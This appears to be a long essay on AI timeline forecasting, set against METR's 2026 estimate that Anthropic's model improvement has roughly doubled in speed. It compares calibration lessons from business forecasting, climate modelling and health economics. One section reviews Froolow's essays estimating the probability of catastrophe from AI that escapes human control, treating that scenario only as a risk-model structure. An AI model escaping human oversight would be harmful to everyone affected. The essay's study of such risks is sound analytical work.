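
That report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

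The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterward. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval has the same weakness as the intervals of timeline models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered more than the sampling error. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which is outside METR's interval (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

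METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check either conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

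### A wide range of dates and a narrow range of speeds

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives roughly the same result. The probability of that figure had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three.

If METR's central estimates are right, the probability of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up rises from 4% to about 50%. By the movement rule, a calibrated forecaster should see a 4% forecast rise that far at most 8% of the time. The squared change is 0.21, more than five times the average total of all squared changes to a 4% forecast. Forecasters who publish dozens of predictions will occasionally have a surprise this large, and this one drew attention because it was surprising. The revision is still some evidence that the range was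 too narrow.

The ranges for dates were much wider, so the same model could have a range that seemed wide enough for the arrival of the Automated Coder and one that was too narrow for the speed of research three months ahead. A long tail of late dates does not widen the range of near-term speeds. Critics who want to test a timeline model would learn more from its predictions for the next six months than from the width of its main interval.

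The August figures also suggest that the equations that turn AI ability into research speed may be too pessimistic. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and his forecast for that milestone stayed close to the simulation's. If about a tenth of the runs reached it by early 2027 and fewer than 4% had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, then in most of those fast runs AI was about to automate coding but was not speeding up progress by that much. Raising the estimate of what AI can do would therefore not fully fix the problem.

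The model's history makes that more plausible. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives forecasts three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, and attributes much of the difference to smaller assumed speed-ups before full automation. The surprise in November was a larger speed-up at that stage than the new model allowed for.

An out-of-date input may have contributed too. The August simulation assumed that current progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 15 points a year, about the rate METR found for Anthropic before October 2025. The two indices are not identical, but the simulation may have started from a pace that the leading company had already exceeded.

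### Filtering the old model

For their main November simulation, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimates. They did not change its equations or input ranges. They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
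| Research speed-up gained per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Filtering the runs is the correct way to learn from data if the equations are right. But with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 had a speed-up that large, and those runs combine unusual input values. Typically, AI in these runs already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. If the speed-up came from something the equations leave out, the remaining runs match it for the wrong reason, which leaves little basis for trusting their dates.

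The result also depends on what the filter includes. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the typical run that had reached 1.7 by November was accelerating faster than that. The team looked for mistaken inputs and equations that might explain why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and it published a much earlier date without knowing which part of the model had failed.

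This has a limited effect on the headline forecast, because extrapolating research taste gives 2027 even if automation brings no further acceleration. The extrapolation assumes that the recent pace is real and will continue, but it doesn't depend on knowing what caused that pace.

### Replies to the November update

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster software must improve to double the pace of AI progress. If software normally supplies half the growth in effective compute, it must improve three times as fast to double that growth, and if it supplies two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the required speed-up in labour is the square of the software speed-up, or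 four to nine times.

She raised this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about 12, which she thought matched surprisingly well.

The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli accepted that reasoning at first, then changed his mind. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. On the same assumptions, those answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thought the true effect was larger,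 but not by much.

Tadepalli proposed another cause, faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, experimental compute growing at twice its trend rate speeds up progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects such growth because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

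If he is right, AI's direct share of the acceleration is well below 80%, and the filtered model selects the wrong runs. The extrapolation of recent progress is less affected as long as the company can keep expanding its experiments, but it would fail if the extra computing power were a one-off. He also pointed out that METR's findings are about research on AI, so they are not evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything. Lifland and colleagues gave that later milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

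The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

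That explanation is different from saying the ranges were too narrow. A forecaster who discounts what companies say about themselves, then accepts the same claim from an outside evaluator, will make one large revision instead of several small ones. Discounting the companies' claims was reasonable, since they benefit from impressive numbers. But a forecaster who thought there was a fair chance the claims were true should have given a 1.7-fold speed-up more than a 4% probability.

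### Cotra's range for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would find by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The best AI then had a horizon of about five hours, so her range spanned 1.6 to 3 doublings. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

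Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that took people more than eight hours. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November measurements put the best systems at about 40 hours, or a working week. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it would be a little over 50 hours by the end of December. That would be just outside her January range, on the side where one outcome in five should fall, and her March guess would be about twice as high as the result. A forecaster who kept the original range would have done better than one who discarded it after the first surprise, although the comparisons with both forecasts are rough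 because METR used a larger set of tasks in November.

Cotra's range looks narrow compared with the noise in the measurements. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, METR's 95% interval for the best AI in January implies a 60% interval that spans a factor of 2.8. Cotra's 60% range spanned a factor of 2.7, and it also had to cover a year of unknown progress. She could reasonably ignore much of this noise, because the choice of tasks raises or lowers every AI's score together. Its effect therefore partly cancels out when forecasting METR's next figure from its last, unless METR changes the tasks.

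Her January forecast underestimated progress, as most forecasts did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel out errors that so many forecasters share.

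### The pace of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made many dated predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the figure was 70% to 90%.

Part of that rise came from a change in scoring. In August the team dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the worst misses. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

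The estimated pace of progress also depended on the method of averaging. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. AI 2027 put the automation of coding 21 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives April 2028 at 58% and May 2027 at 84%, so the same results support dates almost a year apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. Accounting for this slowdown delayed the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, by roughly another half year to a year.

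A pace below 100% of the scenario's doesn't show that the forecasters' ranges were wrong. In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. On the whole, they had expected reality to move more slowly than the scenario.

AI's contribution to software research is the measure that matters most for the forecasts, and it is also the least settled. In August, it was much further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. In November, they read METR's assessment as putting the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in between, but some of the swing may reflect a change of source, since the August figure was the authors' own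 estimate and the November one depends on METR's guess of 80%.

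## What other fields found when they measured structural error

AI forecasters have so far checked only a few short-range predictions against outcomes, and no predictions of milestones. Business forecasters can check their intervals against thousands of outcomes, and climate researchers can compare dozens of models built by separate teams. Results from these fields give mixed support to critics of timeline models. In business forecasting, outcomes fell outside a single model's intervals far too often. But in a large comparison of climate-economics models, uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than the choice of model for almost every result.

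### Business forecasts: intervals that miss too often

Since the 1980s the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions. Entrants get the history of many real time series, such as a firm's sales or a country's output, and forecast later values that the organisers held back. The first M-Competition used 1,001 series.

*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* counted how often values fell outside the stated confidence intervals. The share was close to the theoretical rate in the data used to fit each model, but much higher in later data for the great majority of series, methods and forecast horizons.

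The difference between the two results suggests the cause. Forecasters calculate a standard interval from how far past values scatter around the fitted curve, assuming that future values will scatter as much. The interval usually leaves out errors in the estimated parameters, the chance that the forecaster picked the wrong curve, and the chance that the series will start to behave differently. None of these shows up in the fit, because the forecaster chose the curve to match the past values. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), who entered a later competition, think economic forecasting is hard largely because the behaviour of series keeps changing.

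The excess misses therefore measure everything the interval left out, and structural error is only part of that. A small calculation shows how quickly coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, falls. If the errors follow a bell curve and are really k times as large as the model implies, a 95% interval has

coverage = P(|Z| < 1.96 / k)

where Z is a standard normal variable. Coverage is 88% when k is 1.25, 81% when it is 1.5 and 67% when it is 2.

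In 2018 the M4 competition made intervals part of the contest. It had 100,000 series and 61 methods, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*. The organisers published two measures of the intervals, which MOFC's *M4 competition* lists (MOFC is the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center). One is the gap between a method's coverage and 95%. The other, which decided the ranking, is

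score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

scaled by how much the series usually changes. Lower scores are better. The 40 is 2 divided by the 5% miss rate, and with that penalty a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest range.

In the M4 competition, the two entrants with the most accurate forecasts also got their 95% intervals right. University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory* describes their methods as the first known to do so. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several models. Some combinations were simple, such as the median of a few standard models' results used in Petropoulos and Svetunkov's *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) chose models and weights for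 each series based on its features, and beat a wide range of benchmarks on both forecasts and intervals.

Averaging several timeline models would do little on its own to fix their intervals. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* compares two standard methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, on 756 quarterly series. Eight quarters ahead, the methods had average errors of 1.79 and 1.82 on a common scale. Averaging their forecasts gave an error of 1.75, about 3% below the mean of the two. Under the formula for averaging correlated errors, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.88 between the methods' errors. Although the two methods use quite different equations, together they are equivalent to only about 1.06 independent methods.

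Both methods extrapolate the same history, so they miss the same turns. Timeline models that share data have no obvious reason to do better.

Intervals also improve when forecasters use past errors to set their width. M4 entrants could hold back recent values from 100,000 series and adjust their intervals until they contained those values at the intended rate. The study of the original competition provided tables to help users build more realistic intervals. Nobody can make such a table for the Automated Coder, because it will arrive at most once. Forecasters could calibrate their intervals for METR's next time-horizon measurement or the next year's revenue, but a correction learned over six months may be much too small for a forecast that extrapolates over 15 doublings.

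A cruder remedy can be used without data on outcomes. The software in *Forecast Combination* (2016) averages two models' forecasts, but its interval runs from the lower of their two lower limits to the higher of their two upper limits. This rule gives a range of 32 to 109 months for the first worked example, with its constant and shrinking doubling times. The range covers the gap between the curves, but nobody knows how likely it is to contain the actual outcome.

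### Climate models: a 90% spread treated as a 66% range

Climate scientists have two ways to explore uncertainty in their models. *Long-term Climate Change* (Collins, Knutti and colleagues, 2013) describes both in the fifth assessment of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. In a perturbed physics ensemble, researchers rerun one model with different values for its uncertain parameters. In a multi-model ensemble, they compare separate teams' models, which differ in their equations, numerical methods and the processes they include. The two methods produce different distributions of future climate, so neither can replace the other.

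By this classification, a Monte Carlo simulation of a timeline model is a perturbed physics ensemble. So is a comparison of Kokotajlo's, Halstead's and Lifland's inputs, because all three used the same equations. Comparing GATE with the AI Futures Model comes closer to a multi-model ensemble, though it includes only two models.

Collins and colleagues had up to 42 climate models but did not treat the spread as a full measure of uncertainty. Teams decide whether to take part, so the models are not a random or systematic sample. They share components and may share errors. They may also all omit some possible processes, such as the release of methane from frozen deposits. The chapter therefore uses "model spread" for the range of results and "model uncertainty" for the broader doubt about how well any of the models represents the real climate.

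For the scenario with the highest emissions, the average projection from 39 models was 3.7°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a 5 to 95% range of 2.6°C to 4.8°C. Taken at face value, that range has a 90% chance of containing the actual warming. The IPCC judged it only "likely" to do so, its term for a probability of at least 66%.

Evidence beyond the spread of the models supported the downgrade. Late-century warming depends mostly on the transient climate response, which is how much the planet has warmed by the time a steady rise in carbon dioxide has doubled its concentration. Several lines of evidence, including observations, gave a likely range for this response that was about the same as the models' 5 to 95% range. Collins and colleagues also used the downgrade to allow for uncertainty about how strongly gases and particles alter the planet's energy balance. They described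 the result as an expert assessment and said no agreed formal method existed.

"Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the label allows the most widening if the true probability is exactly 66%. In a bell curve, the middle 90% extends 1.64 standard deviations each way and the middle 66% extends 0.95. The real standard deviation would then be 1.7 times the models' and the variance three times as large, and a true 90% range would run from about 1.7°C to 5.7°C.

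Davidson widened the Full Takeoff Model's range by a similar factor, 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, but he chose that factor by eye and had no quantity like the transient climate response to check it against.

The IPCC was also cautious about carrying short-term evidence forward. For 2016–2035, it expected somewhat less warming than the models' spread implied, partly because some models seemed to respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. It did not extend that correction to later decades because it could not quantify the effect there. Lifland and colleagues did carry short-term evidence forward in November 2026, when they filtered their simulation by METR's estimate of current research speed. This is more defensible for their forecast, which covered the next year or so, than it would be for a forecast of 2080.

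Climate scientists have much stronger theory and more data than timeline modellers. Their equations for moving air and water come from established physics, and their temperature records go back to the 19th century. Even so, they disagree about whether their model ensembles are well calibrated. Some studies found that the spread of model results works as a good probability forecast for some large-scale quantities, while others argued that it undersamples the extremes. In most cases the IPCC gave every model equal weight, because it could not show that models with a better match to the past made more reliable projections. Forecasters using METR's data are in a similar position, because several growth curves fit the past about equally well.

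### Climate economics: a case where inputs mattered more

Integrated assessment models connect economic growth, emissions and warming, and some also estimate the damage warming causes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) used six integrated assessment models to measure how much uncertainty came from the inputs and how much from the choice of model.

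The researchers varied three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each team ran its model on a grid of five values per input, or 125 combinations. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each model's results and used it in place of the full model, which made a million random draws practical. They applied the same distributions of changes to the inputs in every model, so any remaining differences in the results came from the models.

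For each result, Gillingham and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the six models' averages by the total standard deviation. Squaring that ratio gives the share of the variance due to differences between models. The last column of the table shows the coverage that a 95% interval would have if it varied the inputs but ignored those differences, assuming all the distributions are bell curves.

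| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output in 2100 | 0.14 | 2% | 95% |
| Temperature in 2100 | 0.26 | 7% | 94% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 | 14% | 93% |
| Climate damages in 2100 | 0.45 | 20% | 92% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | 0.80 | 64% | 76% |

(The social cost of carbon is the total harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Only three of the models calculate it or the damages, and both are skewed, so those two coverage figures are rough.)

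An analyst who varied the inputs of one typical model would have captured almost all the uncertainty about temperature found across the six models. This counts against the general claim that a distribution from one set of equations must be far too narrow. Gillingham and colleagues criticized the opposite habit of treating the spread between models as the whole uncertainty. That spread understated the uncertainty about temperature by a factor of almost four. Timeline forecasters could make the same mistake if they are reassured by different models giving similar medians.

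Several features of the comparison may have made the models look more alike than they are. Their central projections were very close. Gillingham and colleagues thought this was probably because the teams had taken part in earlier comparisons and may have revised their models towards similar baselines. Such revisions would bring the models into closer agreement without necessarily making them more accurate.

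The design also removed some structural differences before they could be measured. The models represent technological change too differently to share an input, so each team adjusted its own model's settings until output per person varied over the same range in every model. This made the comparison possible but removed much of the disagreement about how technology drives growth. Tuning every AI timelines model to the same rate of software progress before comparing them would similarly understate how much they disagree.

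Another limit is that the ratio counts only differences between the models' averages. The effect of climate sensitivity on temperature in 2100 varied by a factor of two and a half between models, so their distributions differ in width. The temperature with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranged from 5.6°C to 7.2°C across models. The choice of model therefore matters more for extreme outcomes than the 7% suggests.

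The structural share also depends on how wide the input ranges are. The range for economic growth came from 13 economists and had a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. If growth is one standard deviation faster for 90 years, the world economy ends up 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be. If all three input ranges had been half as wide, the models' share of the temperature variance would have been about a quarter instead of 7%. The economists' wide range may reflect doubt about what causes growth, in which case some structural uncertainty was counted as input uncertainty.

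The same caution applies to the first worked example, where the choice of growth curve produced four fifths of the variance. The first doubling time varied only from 4 to 7 months, and a wider range would have reduced the curve's share.

The social cost of carbon is the exception in the table because it depends on how warming harms the economy, and there is little evidence of the harm at temperatures nobody has experienced. Its median was about $18 a tonne in one model, $15 in another and $2 in the third, which assumes much less damage.

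*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) examined this quantity with a far larger sample, 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Discount rates and the parameters of the damage equations accounted for only 35% of the variance the analysis could explain. Most of the rest came from the structure of the models. For example, letting climate change permanently slow economic growth, instead of only reducing output in a given year, raised the estimate by around half.

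Moore and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias from Gillingham's, because most of the papers in it were written to test the effect of changing one or two structural features of a simple model. The experts they surveyed still thought the literature had tried too few structures and that its estimates were too low. Reweighting the estimates to match the experts' views on structure and discounting raised the average from $132 to $283. Omitting structures had lowered the centre of the distribution as well as narrowing its spread.

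AI timelines resemble both cases in part. In the compute-based models, new input values moved the date more than Davidson's feedback loop did, much as inputs dominated the temperature results. But a date for the Automated Coder also depends on how a measured quantity, such as the time horizon, relates to a milestone that no AI has reached. This relationship is more like the damage equation than the temperature calculation, so the last row of the table is probably the better guide. Climate economists will observe a temperature every year, but a timeline modeller who compared models in the same way would learn only how far they disagree, because there would be no outcomes against which to measure any error they all share.

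### Health economics and two essays on AI risk

Health economists build models to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Besides varying the inputs, they may run a structural sensitivity analysis, which means rebuilding the model with a different structure and reporting how the answer changes. For instance, they might let a drug's benefit fade after patients stop taking it.

An analyst with a background in this field, who writes as Froolow, applied both kinds of test to AI risk in two essays, from 2022 and 2023. They estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, rather than a date. Both start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model, which breaks the route to catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities.

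The 2022 essay kept this structure and varied the probabilities. Froolow's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true figure was below 3%, far below what most experts believed. His estimate is low because, when six independent probabilities are uncertain, their typical product is much lower than their average product, which equals the product of their averages. For example, if each step is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, the average risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, while the median is 0.3³ × 0.9³, or 2%.

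A reader objected that the model's structure produced low estimates, because catastrophe required all six steps to go wrong. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would give a higher risk, and sampling within the six-step model could not reveal that. Froolow accepted that some of his claims were too strong as statements about AI catastrophe in general, but replied that other structures might also lower the risk of the particular scenario he had studied.

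In 2023 Froolow changed the structure of Carlsmith's model. The original doesn't represent when events happen, so it can't include the possibility that someone solves the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably do what people intend) before a catastrophe. In Froolow's version, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to alignment could come first, and whichever did prevented the other two.

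The dates came from Froolow's own survey of people concerned with AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only those medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, so drawing dates at random from the answers sometimes put it before the catastrophe. Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its average so that sampling those probabilities could not change the result. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

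That is a large effect for one assumption, but part of the lost probability went to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so humanity's total risk fell by less than a third. One weakness of the new structure is its assumption that a single breakthrough would reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI to zero. Froolow acknowledged flaws in the survey and did not claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's in general, since the extra detail created new ways to be wrong.

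The two essays do not show whether structure or inputs matter more. The drops to 1.6% and 6.7% are not directly comparable, because the 1.6% describes a typical simulated world and the 6.7% is an average over all of them.

Froolow's change applies directly to timeline models, which usually treat the milestone as the only event that can happen. A war, a ban or a collapse in investment could come first. If such an event has a constant 3% chance each year, an AI that would otherwise arrive in 5 years has an 86% chance of arriving without interruption, and one that would take 20 years has a 54% chance. Including interruptions therefore removes more probability from late dates than from early ones and moves it to "later still" or "never". The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no deliberate slowdowns, so a reader who wants an unconditional date has to account for them.

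Health economists can compare parts of their models with clinical trials and patient records, but Froolow had only survey answers. No future event could show whether 9.8% or 6.7% was the better estimate, because both are compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening.

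## Methods for including structural uncertainty, and their limits

Froolow rebuilt a risk model and showed how much its result changed, but gave no rule for combining the old and new results. Statisticians have a standard rule for this, and other methods widen a forecast without a second model. For AI timelines, each of these methods requires at least one number that nobody can yet estimate from data on AI.

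### Weighting models by how well they fit

Bayesian model averaging turns the forecasts of several structures, S₁, S₂ and so on, into a single distribution. In Draper's notation,

p(y | x) = Σ p(Sᵢ | x) × p(y | x, Sᵢ)

where y is the quantity to forecast and x is the data. Each structure's own forecast counts in proportion to the probability of that structure after seeing the data, which is

p(Sᵢ | x) ∝ p(Sᵢ) × p(x | Sᵢ)

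Here p(Sᵢ) is the weight the analyst gave the structure before seeing the data, and p(x | Sᵢ) is the probability of the data under that structure, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible in advance. Because of this averaging, a flexible curve that could have fitted almost anything gains less weight from a good fit than a rigid one does.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warned that analysts who ignore model uncertainty make riskier decisions than they think, and reported better predictions from averaging in several examples. In one example, they sorted patients with liver disease into risk groups. Of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that choose a single model, though each percentage had a standard error of five or six points. Draper, in a published comment,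 thought the gain from averaging could be modest, and expected it to be smaller when observations greatly outnumber the candidate variables.

Timeline models have few observations, so by that reasoning they should gain a lot from averaging, but the shortage of data also makes the weights hard to estimate. The scores that Moss used to compare four growth curves were within six points of each other. The scores are logarithms, so converting them directly into weights could favour the best curve over the worst by 400 to one. On the longer record going back to GPT-2, the largest gap was about three points, which would make the ratio 20 to one.

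Those ratios are unreliable because the scores are estimates with errors, and they measure how well a curve predicts other results from the same years, while the forecast concerns years with no results. When the fits are tied, as Moss considered them to be, the second formula simply returns the analyst's prior weights. Lifland's 90% on superexponential growth is one such weight.

Judgement is even harder to avoid when the models forecast different milestones from different data, because there is no shared data on which to compare their fit. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI weighted several timeline models by judgement, which at least lets readers see and dispute the weights.

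Averaging models doesn't remove an error that they all share, whatever weights are used. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Moore's law extrapolates from the date, and Wright's law from the number of units produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have left most of the error.

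### Three growth curves in one forecast

Moss's crossing dates show what averaging does to a timeline. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a mean date and a 95% credible interval for when each curve reaches a time horizon of 125 years at 50% success. A 95% interval of a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, which gives the figures in the table. (The approximation is rough, because the intervals for the two accelerating curves extend further on the late side.)

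| Curve | Mean date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | July 2032 | 7 months |
| Power law | June 2030 | 13 months |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | 11 months |
| Equal mixture of all three | December 2030 | 17 months |

The variance within each curve averages 111 squared months. The three curves' mean dates vary around December 2030 with a variance of 180. The total variance is therefore 291, which gives a standard deviation of 17 months. The choice of curve accounts for 62% of the total variance.

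The share of variance attributed to the choice of curve is probably a little too high. Moss warned that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as known when many are rough guesses. If every curve's standard deviation were 50% larger, the mixture's standard deviation would rise to 21 months and the choice of curve would account for 42% of the variance.

The prior weights on the curves affect the mean date of the forecast as well as its spread. The mean is January 2032 with 80% on the linear curve and 10% on each of the other two, but June 2030 with 10% on the linear curve and 45% on each of the others. Two people who agree about every measurement can therefore have mean forecasts 19 months apart.

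This mixture still assumes that AI will reach the threshold. Moss's fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches it, and has no mean date to average. For example, a forecaster could give 20% to a curve that never reaches the threshold and divide the remaining 80% equally among the other three.

| Percentile | Three curves | With 20% on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | February 2029 | April 2029 |
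| 50th | November 2030 | August 2031 |
| 75th | March 2032 | January 2033 |
| 79th | May 2032 | August 2033 |
| 90th | November 2032 | Never |

The early dates hardly move and the median shifts by nine months, but there is no date from the 80th percentile upwards. Equal weights on all four of Moss's curves would put 25% on "never", so there would be no date from the 75th percentile upwards. The mean and standard deviation become infinite, so they are no longer useful, and neither is the split of variance into a part within the curves and a part between them. A forecaster who takes stalled progress seriously has to report percentiles and the probability of "never", which a chart that ends in 2040 will not show.

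### Estimating the model's own error

Averaging needs rival models. A discrepancy term needs only one model and some measurements to compare with it. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed learning a model's inadequacy from the gap that remains when its inputs take their best-fitting values. They tested the method on data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, writes the idea as

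y(x) = ρ × m(x, θ) + d(x) + ε(x)

where y is the measurement at x (in a timeline model, x could be a date), m is the model's prediction with inputs θ, ρ is an unknown scaling constant and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy, d, is a whole function, since a model can be nearly right in one place and badly wrong in another. The analyst usually describes it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

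Measurements constrain the discrepancy d over the range they cover, but beyond that range the forecast depends on how the analyst assumes d behaves. For example, by early 2026, nine months of fast growth had put METR's horizons 1.3 doublings above the trend line, which doubles every seven months. If the horizon was 5 hours at that point, a target of one working month was 5.1 doublings away. If the discrepancy stays at 1.3 doublings, growth returns to the old pace and reaching the target takes 35 months. If the discrepancy keeps growing at the same rate, the horizon doubles every three and a half months and reaching the target takes 18 months.

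Nine months of measurements are compatible with both. When Lifland manually moved the AI Futures Model's dates later, he was in effect choosing a discrepancy between the model and reality for years that had no measurements.

Past forecasts of other technologies offer some evidence on how such errors grow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that accumulate. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the forecaster has m yearly changes to estimate the trend from, and the forecast looks τ years ahead, then

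E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term represents accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. The fraction in front accounts for K being estimated from a short record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of data. The squared errors grew with τ much as predicted but were about twice as large. The fit became good once they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. Some of the technologies had breaks in trend that the forecasts did not model. The measured errors include the effects of these breaks, so a forecast interval based on those errors covers some structural change even when its cause is unknown.

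We can apply this method roughly to METR's first forecast, which extended six years of data by about 4.6 years to put a one-month horizon in late 2029. With the correction for shocks that carry over, the forecast error's standard deviation is 3.7 times the yearly noise. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, and fitted two curves to that relationship. For something that doubles every seven months, one year's typical shock is a factor of 1.8 on one curve and 2.5 on the other. The resulting 80% intervals are four and a half and seven years wide, compared with about two years for METR's. At the latest measured pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. That date is outside METR's interval, at the edge of the narrower of these two, and well inside the wider one.

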